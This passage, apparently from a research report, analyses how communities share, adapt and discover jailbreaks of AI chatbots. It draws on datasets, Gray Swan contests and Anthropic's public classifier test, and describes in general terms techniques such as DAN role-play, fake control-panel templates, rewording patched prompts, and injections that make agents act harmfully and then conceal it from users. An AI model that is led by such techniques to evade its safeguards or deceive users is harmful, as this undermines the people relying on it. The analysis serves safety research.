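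Archives should also contain good exploits that hardly anybody tried. Researchers can use this prediction to distinguish cascades from ordinary differences in popularity, particularly if they account for how hard each exploit is to test. An exploit that users can paste and check in seconds shouldn't remain neglected for long. Neglect should be more common among methods that take hours to learn, work only occasionally or produce answers that an amateur can't judge. If neglected exploits are just as common when testing is easy, the more likely cause is that people never saw them.

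Cascade theory predicts that users will abandon popular exploits suddenly. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a little bad news can end a cascade of any size because cascades don't get stronger as more people join, unlike conformity driven by a wish to fit in or a fear of punishment. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because people disliked the taste.

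Updates that leave an exploit working test this prediction better than patches that disable it, because users would abandon a disabled exploit regardless of why they had adopted it. In the cascade model, the possibility of a change can lead people to rely on their own evidence again. The 2021 review gives an example in which, after a hundred choices, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed. The crowd switches with a probability of just over 9%, so some of the switches are mistakes. Forum users should likewise drop some exploits after updates that didn't affect those exploits. To check this, a researcher would need access to the AI model from before and after the update, and a record of when people stopped using each exploit.

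## Whether user communities improve exploits or mainly recirculate them

There is plenty of public evidence that people who share jailbreaks copy and modify them, but much weaker evidence that this made the jailbreaks better. The most detailed records come from 2023, when users could often jailbreak a leading chatbot by pasting in a paragraph from the internet.

*Do Anything Now* covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites that collect prompts. It identifies 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' own tags. Three people then independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

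### Families of similar texts

To find related jailbreaks, the researchers compared every possible pair, nearly a million pairs in total. They measured edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing "cart" to "car", for example, takes one edit. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two jailbreaks that scored above 0.5. A standard algorithm then divided this network into 131 clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. The researchers call these clusters of texts "communities", though the term doesn't refer to groups of people here.

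About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, two accounts shared the jailbreaks in a small cluster over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger cluster over 208 days.

The earliest large cluster contains the original DAN ("do anything now") jailbreak and its close variants, which tell ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Another large cluster appeared a month later. Its jailbreaks combined several techniques, including deception and claims of special privileges, and were more than twice as long on average.

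Shared wording is good evidence of copying, and better evidence than a shared strategy. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports an experiment in which 41 of the 43 participants in the "Expert" groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords and character names. Some novices came up with similar strategies on their own. A researcher who grouped jailbreaks by strategy would therefore mistake some independent inventions for copies.

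Few people kept refining jailbreaks over a long period. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared just one. Only 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most productive account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. On the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 183 accounts posted jailbreaks, a little over 1% of its about 13,500 members. Other members often discussed in the comments whether a jailbreak worked, so some may have helped by testing.

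### How jailbreaks moved between sites

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. Those that started on Discord spread to other platforms more slowly. One cluster took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another to keep it off public sites.

Until August 2023, most of each month's jailbreaks in the collection came from Reddit and Discord, but from September over 75% came from the websites. Two of the newest large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users publish prompts for others to run.

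This shift may partly reflect a change in what people were sharing. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 2,674 distinct entries marked as jailbreaks in the dataset from *Do Anything Now* and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Another 1,036, all from FlowGPT, were mostly long role-play scenarios meant to produce explicit content. Such a scenario may work for its writer without helping anyone get past a model's safeguards on another subject.

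### Did later versions work better?

The researchers tested five jailbreaks from each of the eleven largest clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. They combined each jailbreak with 390 forbidden questions and asked every question five times. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, all long superseded. On GPT-3.5, they also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller clusters and repeated the tests on later versions of the model.

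| GPT-3.5 results | Eleven largest clusters | Smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks tested | 55 | 129 |
| Average success rate, March 2023 version | 69% | 64% |
| Share of jailbreaks that succeeded over 80% of the time, March version | 67% | 39% |
| Average success rate, June 2023 version | 67% | 61% |
| Average success rate, November 2023 version | 10% | 16% |
| Success rate of the best jailbreak, November version | 48% | 87% |

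Jailbreaks from the large clusters worked slightly better on average, and more of them were very reliable. But the averages are hard to interpret because the March version answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, including nearly all those about political lobbying. It answered only 5% of the questions about illegal activities without one, and on those questions jailbreaks from small and large clusters worked about equally well, at 53% and 52%.

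Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, and their average length peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Among the 55 jailbreaks from large clusters, length correlated only weakly with success (0.16), which could easily be due to chance. The newest clusters were not reliably more effective either. Users may have been adding text that did nothing, or the additions may have helped against updates that came after the March version.

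The best evidence for improvement comes from successive versions of the DAN jailbreak. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 jailbreaks from the website JailbreakChat and found that later versions of DAN succeeded more often than earlier ones. But OpenAI had already made the older versions less effective by the time of the test, so later versions would have done better even if every version had worked equally well when it was new. The result shows that users replaced exploits as they stopped working, but not that the replacements were better than the originals had been at first.

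In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for improvement by measuring the complexity of conversations. They gathered 2.2 million conversations, including logs from two DEF CON contests, and analysed a sample of 103,981. Their measures included length, variety of vocabulary, and how well a small language model could predict the text. If users were building more elaborate exploits over time, some of these measures should have risen.

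Jailbreak attempts hardly changed, and they were barely more complex than ordinary conversation. The largest difference was in length. A randomly chosen user message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and that the common account of an escalating arms race is wrong.

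Their definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion doubtful. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a successful one if it rated the model's side as toxic too. By this definition, swearing at a chatbot is an attempted jailbreak, but politely tricking it into explaining how to grow a pathogen is not. An exploit can also improve without becoming more complex. In addition, the finding about change over time comes from a single dataset, WildChat, which records conversations with a public chatbot.

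### What the votes on JailbreakChat can show

Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat from February to December 2023. The site ranked jailbreaks by upvotes minus downvotes. The archived votes for 76 jailbreaks show that favourites changed during the year.

The votes don't measure how often people used a jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage. They assumed that half of all choices came from novices, who pick each jailbreak in proportion to its net votes, and half from experienced users, who pick each one in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. The invented numbers below illustrate this for three jailbreaks on one day.

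| | Net votes | Votes gained that day | Novices' choices | Experienced users' choices | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Steady riser | 60 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Newcomer | 40 | 8 | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The simulation drew ten jailbreaks a day by this rule, about 3,000 in all. It treated the day a jailbreak received the most net votes as the day it first appeared, and ignored all earlier votes. In the resulting chart, one jailbreak after another rises to dominate the daily choices and then fades. Because the researchers had assumed that users follow the crowd, this pattern is not evidence for an information cascade.

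The same caution applies to their finding that jailbreaks change slowly. They trained a detector on the first month of data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A detector retrained every week on its own predictions continued to catch almost all of them. But the simulated choices make up about three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the data, and they repeat the same 76 texts about 39 times each, with different forbidden questions attached. A detector that had learned some of those texts in the first month would recognise them later. JailbreakChat also stopped updating after May, according to *Do Anything Now*, so later votes probably concerned old jailbreaks more than new ones.

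### Records from 2025 and 2026

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct exploits from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each exploit in 71 ways, such as adding an emotional appeal or encoding the text, and tried the altered versions on nine commercial models.

Exploits from Discord were the most numerous and succeeded most often, 2.8% of the time compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. Gasmi and colleagues suggest that Discord users improve exploits faster because they can work together in real time. They can't test this explanation with their data, because they collected the exploits at a single point in time and didn't track how users changed them. The differences were also small, and the researchers altered every exploit before measuring how often it succeeded.

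The collection suggests that users would struggle to build one set of tricks that works on every model. Only 12 of the 71 kinds of alteration succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. In 2023, by contrast, the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT succeeded over 90% of the time on four models from other makers.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on over 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, covering more than 15 years. They found that after late 2024, jailbreaks became hard to find there and usually worked for only a few days or a week. This is evidence against the idea that the community steadily accumulates better exploits, at least in public. Criminals may also have had little reason to improve jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled offenders got more use from ready-made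 scripts than from AI coding tools, and that most people who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products.

### The predictions from cultural evolution

Good evidence supports the prediction that exploits would have traceable ancestors. Users reused one another's wording, and many jailbreaks fall into families of similar texts. Inie and colleagues also found that people were careful to credit others for their ideas. The prediction that later versions would work better than their ancestors on the same model remains unproven. Liu and colleagues' result for DAN favours it, but patches alone could explain that result.

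Theory also predicts that most successful new exploits will be tweaks, with occasional leaps to something different. The large clusters contain many close variants, and nearly all the jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues tested (76 of 78) involved some form of pretending. Real chat logs seem more varied. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in users' conversations and found that the most common ones made up only a small fraction of the total. Some of this contrast arises because "pretending" covers many tactics. The prediction about success is untested because nobody has compared how often tweaks and leaps succeed.

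No one has properly tested whether larger communities improve their exploits faster. Gasmi and colleagues didn't relate the success of Discord exploits in 2025 to the number of people altering exploits on each platform. The large clusters from 2023 don't settle the question either, since a cluster may be large because its jailbreaks worked well from the start.

Exploits differed by platform in 2025. About half of those from Discord relied on psychological pressure, while two-thirds of those from GitHub were technical. This fits the prediction that partly separate groups keep more variety, but the platforms may simply attract different people. The more interesting prediction is that groups will combine their methods once they make contact. The 2023 record includes jailbreaks that combine several techniques, but it doesn't show whether those techniques came from groups that had previously been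 separate.

The prediction that exploits will fail in batches has the strongest support. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 71% of the jailbreaks from large clusters succeeded less than 10% of the time, while asking the same questions directly worked 42% of the time. The model refused to add one and one when the question came with a disabled jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had started to detect the jailbreaks themselves. Small changes in wording got many of them working again, raising the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%. A patch can therefore disable a whole family of exploits at once without stopping users who are willing to reword them.

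Three jailbreaks from the small clusters still succeeded over 80% of the time after the November update, while none of those tested from the large clusters did. This difference could be due to chance, because even if such survivors were equally common in both groups, a sample of 55 would have more than a one-in-four chance of containing none. It could also mean that OpenAI had dealt with the popular jailbreaks first. No one has tested whether communities with several unrelated families of exploits recover faster from a patch.

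### The predictions from cascade theory

If users follow the crowd, widely shared exploits should be more popular than their quality justifies, and the 2023 figures are somewhat consistent with that. Large clusters had about twelve times as many accounts sharing their jailbreaks as small ones did, but their average success rate was only four percentage points higher. But a randomly chosen jailbreak from a large cluster was much more likely to be very reliable, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. Users may also have cared about more than success. For example, the jailbreaks in one large cluster included an instruction to swear in every sentence, and users who enjoyed that would have had good reason to choose them over equally effective ones.

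No study has compared the attention exploits get on websites that sort them by votes with the attention they get on websites that sort them by date. JailbreakChat's votes can't show how much sorting matters, because its most popular jailbreaks were also the easiest to see. Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the effects of popularity and position in an online experiment and found that displayed popularity had about half as much effect on people's choices as position and content did. Some apparent crowd-following may therefore be people clicking on whatever is at the top.

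The prediction that a few lucky early votes can make an exploit popular is also untested. Different exploits were popular on different platforms, as cascade theory predicts, but this would also happen if the platforms' users had different interests.

Some exploits worked well but were shared by few people. Of the 129 jailbreaks from small clusters, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time. However, anyone could paste these into a chatbot and check them within minutes, and cascade theory predicts that neglect will be rare when testing is that easy. More likely, most users never came across them. Finding that neglect is more common among exploits that are hard to test would be better evidence for a cascade, but nobody has checked this.

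The last prediction is that users will suddenly drop popular exploits that still work. In six of the eleven largest clusters, the final recorded jailbreak appeared before the November update, although jailbreaks from these clusters generally still worked on the June version. Users may have abandoned them too early, but ChatGPT also received an update in September, and some of the sources had stopped supplying jailbreaks by then. The dates also show when people stopped posting new versions, and many may have kept using the old ones.

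### Why the records are incomplete

Researchers mostly see what people post in public. They know about the Discord cluster that took months to reach other sites only because it eventually spread and they had access to that server. Other clusters may never have left private chats. Gasmi and colleagues rated the risk of each exploit from 0 to 100 and found none above 47. They suspect that people keep the most serious exploits private. These communities may instead seldom find any, and researchers can't tell from public data which explanation is right.

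Public records are also getting harder to collect. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when the forum had over 229,000 users. Researchers who want to continue the 2023 study have lost one of its main sources, and some of the forum's members have probably moved to places that are harder to observe.

Users seldom post their failures, so an archive may show a single large improvement when someone actually tried forty versions before one worked. This makes large one-step improvements look more common, and tinkering look more productive, than they are.

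Developers' updates also make it hard to tell from success rates whether users are improving their exploits. If users improve an exploit by 10% while an update makes the model 10% harder to break, the success rate stays about the same and the community seems to have made no progress. A falling rate could mean that users have stopped improving their exploits or that the developer has got better at blocking them.

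### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have fitted either theory to the record of shared jailbreaks. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) shows how someone might begin. It studied texts that Facebook users copied and altered, and found that a simple evolutionary process, the Yule model, explained how common the different variants were. In this model, people copy existing texts at random, and each copy has a small chance of becoming a new variant. A few variants become very common even if none is better than the others, because people are more likely to find and copy a variant that already has many copies.

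This makes the Yule model a useful baseline for jailbreaks. A researcher could fit it to a large family and look for variants that spread more than the model predicts. If those variants also worked better when retested, users would have been selecting for quality. If they worked no better, the extra popularity would have some other cause, such as a post by a famous account.

The Facebook researchers also found that people tended to change the beginning and end of a text more than the middle. A four-word phrase from the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70% of the other versions, compared with 59% for the opening phrase and 50% for the last. If jailbreak users do the same, researchers should be able to trace the ancestry of many jailbreaks by comparing the middle of their text, even where nobody recorded who copied whom.

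To measure improvement, researchers would then need to run every version in a family on the same models, many times each. Open models suit this because anyone can keep an old copy. The 2023 tests already include the earliest and latest jailbreak from each large cluster, so comparing those pairs would be an easy first step. Testing Henrich's model would take more work because researchers would have to count the people who altered exploits in each period, including those whose alterations failed.

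Logs of real conversations would supply some of those failures. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzed 2.5 million WildChat conversations from March 2023 to July 2025, using IP addresses to link those that might involve the same user. A similar method could follow someone who pastes in a known jailbreak, fails and changes it. But the data contain only about 1.4 conversations per address, and the researchers treat results about individual users with caution. Their main analysis also excludes everything after August 2024, because automated requests had begun to swamp the ordinary conversations.

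To detect a cascade, a researcher would need to know which exploits each person saw, how popular those exploits appeared and what the person already knew about them. Even complete logs wouldn't provide all of this information. The simplest way to get it would be to run a jailbreak website as an experiment, with tasks that are forbidden but harmless, and randomly vary the vote count each visitor sees for the same exploit.

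## How fast exploits are found, and how many people find them

Forum archives leave out most failed attempts, so they can't show how much effort it takes to find an exploit. Public contests also record failures, and basic probability theory helps interpret their results.

Suppose a model has several distinct flaws, and each attempt has a fixed chance $q$ of hitting a particular one. After $n$ independent attempts, somebody has hit that flaw with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. The expected number of distinct flaws found is the sum of these probabilities over all the flaws:

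$$D(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^n\right].$$

A graph of this sum is called a discovery curve. The table shows the sum for a hypothetical model with three flaws. One attempt in 100 would hit the first flaw, one in 10,000 the second, and one in a million the third.

| Attempts | Chance of having found the common flaw | The uncommon flaw | The rare flaw | Expected distinct flaws | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
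| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% | 1.6 | 101 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% | 2.1 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 2.6 | 10,101 |

People find about 1.1 distinct flaws on average in the first thousand attempts, and only 1.5 more in the next 999,000. The number of successful attempts still rises in proportion to total attempts, because 99% of successes exploit the same common flaw.

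In this example, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about half a flaw. A model with different flaws would have a different curve. If it had 10,000 flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by any given attempt, 1,000 attempts would find about ten of them and 10,000 attempts would find about a hundred, so the rate of discovery would hardly slow.

The formula does not account for learning, copying or patches. Someone who has found one flaw may get better at finding others, and a developer may repair a flaw before anyone finds it again.

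### Estimating whether the next find will be new

Nobody knows the values of $q$ for a real model, so nobody can draw its discovery curve in advance. But a record of past finds is enough to estimate the chance that the next find will be new. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing.

To use the Good–Turing estimate, sort the $N$ finds so far into kinds and count the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these, the chance that the next find is of a new kind is roughly

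$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

To see why, imagine shuffling the finds and looking at the last one. It is of a new kind only if no other find is of the same kind, which is true of $f_1$ of the $N$ finds. The last find is therefore new with probability $f_1/N$, and the next find should be new with about the same probability.

Suppose a contest produces 200 successful jailbreaks, of which 150 use role play, 40 use encoded text, and the other ten each use a method nobody else tried. The next success has about a 5% chance of using a new method. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, about one attempt in 1,000 will reveal one.

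The estimate applies only to the next find, not to how many flaws remain. A 5% chance could come from one flaw that people hit fairly often or thousands they rarely hit. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new way to make a model swear counts as much as a new way to get help with a weapon.

Copying can also distort the estimate. If forty forum users repeat a new exploit from a post, that kind of exploit is counted forty-one times instead of once, and the estimate falls even though the model has just as many undiscovered flaws. The method therefore works better for contests that hide entrants' attacks from one another than for forums. It also assumes that future searchers will resemble past ones, so it can't account for a newcomer with unusual skills.

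### Two large contests

Gray Swan has run public contests on its Arena website since September 2024. Two have detailed published results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the 2025 contest, and Dziemian and colleagues described a later one in March 2026.

| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 days | Three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| People | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
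| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including four in a pilot round |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Attempts per person | About 900 | 585 |
| Successes per person | About 31 | 19 |

In a 2025 competition, entrants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools and written rules. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to a hundred patients' files, and entrants had to make it reveal the records of someone other than the current user. They could talk to most agents directly or hide instructions in material the agent would read. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, and direct conversation succeeded in 5.7%.

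Organisers paid entrants for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. AI judges decided most cases, and entrants could appeal to stronger models and finally to people at the UK AI Security Institute. Some successes only fooled the judge. For example, in a scenario where the agent had to avoid French, an entrant had it repeat one French word that resembles an English one until the reply was long enough to count.

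The later contest focused on indirect prompt injection and set attackers a harder goal. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then write a reply that hid it from the user. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools such as shopping or calendar software, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents.

These success rates are for models without some of their usual protection, because Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to turn off any separate classifiers and filters. The finished products might be harder to break.

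Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. They needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini and about 200 against Claude. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. Attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers, so differences in the number of attackers probably don't explain the gap between Gemini and Claude.

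### Why steady successes don't mean new exploits

In the later contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. But a steady success rate is compatible with almost any number of flaws. The table compares two invented models that both have a success rate of 3%.

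| | Model with one common flaw | Model with 30,000 rare flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt hits a given flaw | 3 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Successes after 10,000 attempts | 300 | 300 |
| Distinct flaws found | 1 | Almost 300 |

The graph of successes is the same for both models. A developer could protect the first with one repair, but 300 repairs to the second would leave 99% of its flaws.

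Entrants in the later contest seem to have reused exploits heavily. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because people had found an effective strategy and applied it again. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time people discovered templates that worked widely.

The most successful template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. It accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Each counted separately toward the total, though all 63 may have depended on a single weakness.

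Removing duplicates didn't solve this problem, because Dziemian and colleagues dropped an attack only if its text exactly matched another attack on the same model in the same scenario. A version with one extra comma would have stayed in the data. They acknowledge that some people tried a single strategy many times, and say they didn't know how best to remove such repetition.

The Good–Turing estimate would depend heavily on how an analyst sorted these attacks. If only exact copies count as the same kind, every remaining attack on a given model and scenario occurs once, so the estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 100%. Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to describe the strategies in the attacks, grouped over 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 broad strategies. Even the strategy with the fewest attempts, emotional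 manipulation, succeeded about 18 times. If the attacks are sorted by these strategies, no kind occurs only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero.

Sorting exploits by template would be a reasonable compromise between sorting by exact text, which separates exploits that differ by a comma, and sorting by broad strategy, such as "fiction", which could group exploits of quite different weaknesses. The British and American government institutes have the full data and could order the successes by time and count how often a new template appeared. If new templates became rarer while successes kept rising, the entrants were mostly reusing what they had found.

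Until somebody does this, the number of successes shouldn't be treated as the number of flaws. The AI Security Institute treated them as the same when it said the 2025 contest had identified "62,000 vulnerabilities".

### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and retried them on all thirteen models to measure how well attacks transfer between models. Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models transferred best.

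| Attacks that had worked on | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a test of transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain the difference, since an attack that gets past a strong defence will often get past a weak one too. Only 44 attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, and entrants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which may have exaggerated the amount of transfer.

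Successful attacks often failed when the researchers retried them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. The contest had tested each attack only once, so some of the 8,648 successes must have been due to chance.

The researchers also tried the existing attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

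The 2025 contest had similar results. Attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Most attacks were specific to one model and scenario, but one template, in which attackers changed only the harmful request, succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models. A single attack from a selected set of 4,700 was enough to make models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios.

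Given these results, the best model to attack depends on the goal. Attacking a weak model produces more successes, but people looking for weaknesses that several companies' models share may learn more from a strong one, even though each success takes much longer.

### How many people do the finding

The later contest had 464 entrants, but the top 50 accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They made roughly 4,800 attempts each on average, while the other 414 made about 79 each.

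The contest had 464 entrants, but two attempts picked at random had at least a 1 in 64 chance of coming from the same person. By this measure of concentration, the contest was at most as diverse as one with 64 equally active entrants.

Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Persistence may explain much of that influence. If the 50 people who made the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes, they tried far more often than everyone else but had about the same success rate per attempt.

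Skill may have mattered more for the templates that worked in many scenarios. Four of the five main families of these attacks each came from a single person, and nine people contributed to the fifth. So individuals could find and develop widely useful exploits alone, without the copying and tinkering that cultural evolution depends on. Contestants had little choice but to work alone, because they couldn't read one another's attacks as forum users can.

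The number of capable attackers may be falling. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack leading models. In the first Arena contest, clever entrants usually jailbroke even the models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill because attackers have to set up test environments and plant instructions in web pages or images.

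About 15,000 people belong to Gray Swan's Discord server, and Fredrikson said the number would have fallen without a lot of work to keep members interested. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how many people can find exploits. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the company has added beginners' challenges to train more people.

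The number of entrants fell from almost 2,000 in 2025 to 464 in the later contest, but the later contest was shorter, offered less than a quarter of the prize money and set more specialised tasks. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the pool of participants is shrinking. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, so its turnout would be a better test of whether money can bring people back.

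### Anthropic's public test

A public test in February 2025 shows more clearly how rare it can be for someone to find an exploit. For a week, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had safety classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough.

| | All users | Users who passed at least one question |
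|---|---|---|
| People | 13,960 | 339 |
| Chats | Over 800,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Estimated hours | Over 10,000 | About 3,700 |

Anthropic's main account of the test gives figures only for the 339 people who passed a question, to show how the system did against people with jailbreaking experience. But Anthropic selected them by their success in the test, so using 339 as the number of participants leaves out more than 13,000 people who tried and passed no questions. The 339 spent about eleven hours each on average, and the rest under half an hour.

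Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team had a universal jailbreak. Another participant had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, partly because it supplied pieces of the final answer. The other two needed methods too specific to count as universal.

Four of the 13,960 users, or about one in 3,500, passed the whole test. If Anthropic had picked 100 users at random, it would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of those four. The chance would have been about 75% if it had picked 100 at random from the 339 who passed at least one question. An open test can therefore help a developer find good candidates for a red team, even if most entrants find nothing.

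It isn't clear why the successes came so late. Participants may have needed several days to work out how to pass the later questions. Anthropic also announced cash prizes two days into the test, which could have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded participants to keep trying.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on a weakness without worrying that it would be fixed.

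In an earlier bug bounty, Anthropic invited people to try to make a prototype of the system answer ten questions. The 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on it in two months, and none found a universal jailbreak. This doesn't show that an open crowd is better than an invited group, because the prototype was stricter than the later system and refused too many harmless requests. Even if both systems had been equally hard to break, and attackers found an average of one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none about three-quarters of the time.

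### What software testing suggests

Software companies have been paying crowds to find flaws for much longer than AI companies have. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues used records of bug bounty programmes to examine Raymond's law. They found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Researchers also have good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remain. A company that wants to keep finding bugs therefore needs newcomers, who bring different skills and may notice what earlier researchers missed.

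In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied searchers that don't differ from one another. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of partly random inputs to other software to make it fail. In tests on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time, they found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find new bugs in the same time grew exponentially, so each additional new bug might require doubling it.

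The three-flaw example at the start of this section has the same pattern with different numbers. Ten times as many machines would find the common flaw ten times sooner, but it would take about a hundred times as many attempts to have the same chance of finding the next one.

Newcomers can help because $q$ depends on the searcher as well as the flaw. Suppose most users have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw on each attempt, but someone who knows an obscure programming language has a one-in-1,000 chance. After 1,000 attempts, that person is as likely to have found the flaw as a typical user is after a million attempts. The four people who each produced a family of widely useful attacks in Gray Swan's contest may have had this kind of advantage.

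The comparison with software has limits. A typical software bounty pays the first person to report a bug, and the company then fixes it, so the number of paid reports is close to the number of distinct flaws. Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid partly for the total number of successes, which gave entrants a reason to reuse a good exploit as often as possible. A reworded exploit may also still work after a developer has trained the model to resist the original version, so an apparently new exploit may rely on a known flaw.

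Like fuzzers, automated attackers can make many attempts with little effort. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, using an AI attacker called Shade that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Few attempts succeeded in any subject, but Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios in cybersecurity, influence operations and other areas. In biology and chemistry, it did so in fewer than half.

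Such results are consistent with each other, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once in 200 attempts. But one method may work in many scenarios, so an attacker can break them all without finding many exploits.

### How long experts take

Professional testers often report how many hours they needed to break a model. The UK AI Security Institute took ten minutes to break one of the two systems described earlier and more than seven hours to break the other, a 40-fold difference in expert effort. Computer Weekly summarised the Institute's wider finding as a rise from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

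In May 2026, The New York Times reported a more recent attack on OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took six hours. The attack may not have produced a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't show that progress had stopped since the previous year.

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put far more work into protecting against a few kinds of misuse. Users can therefore post toxic replies from a model soon after its release even if professionals have correctly reported that it is hard to misuse for biology.

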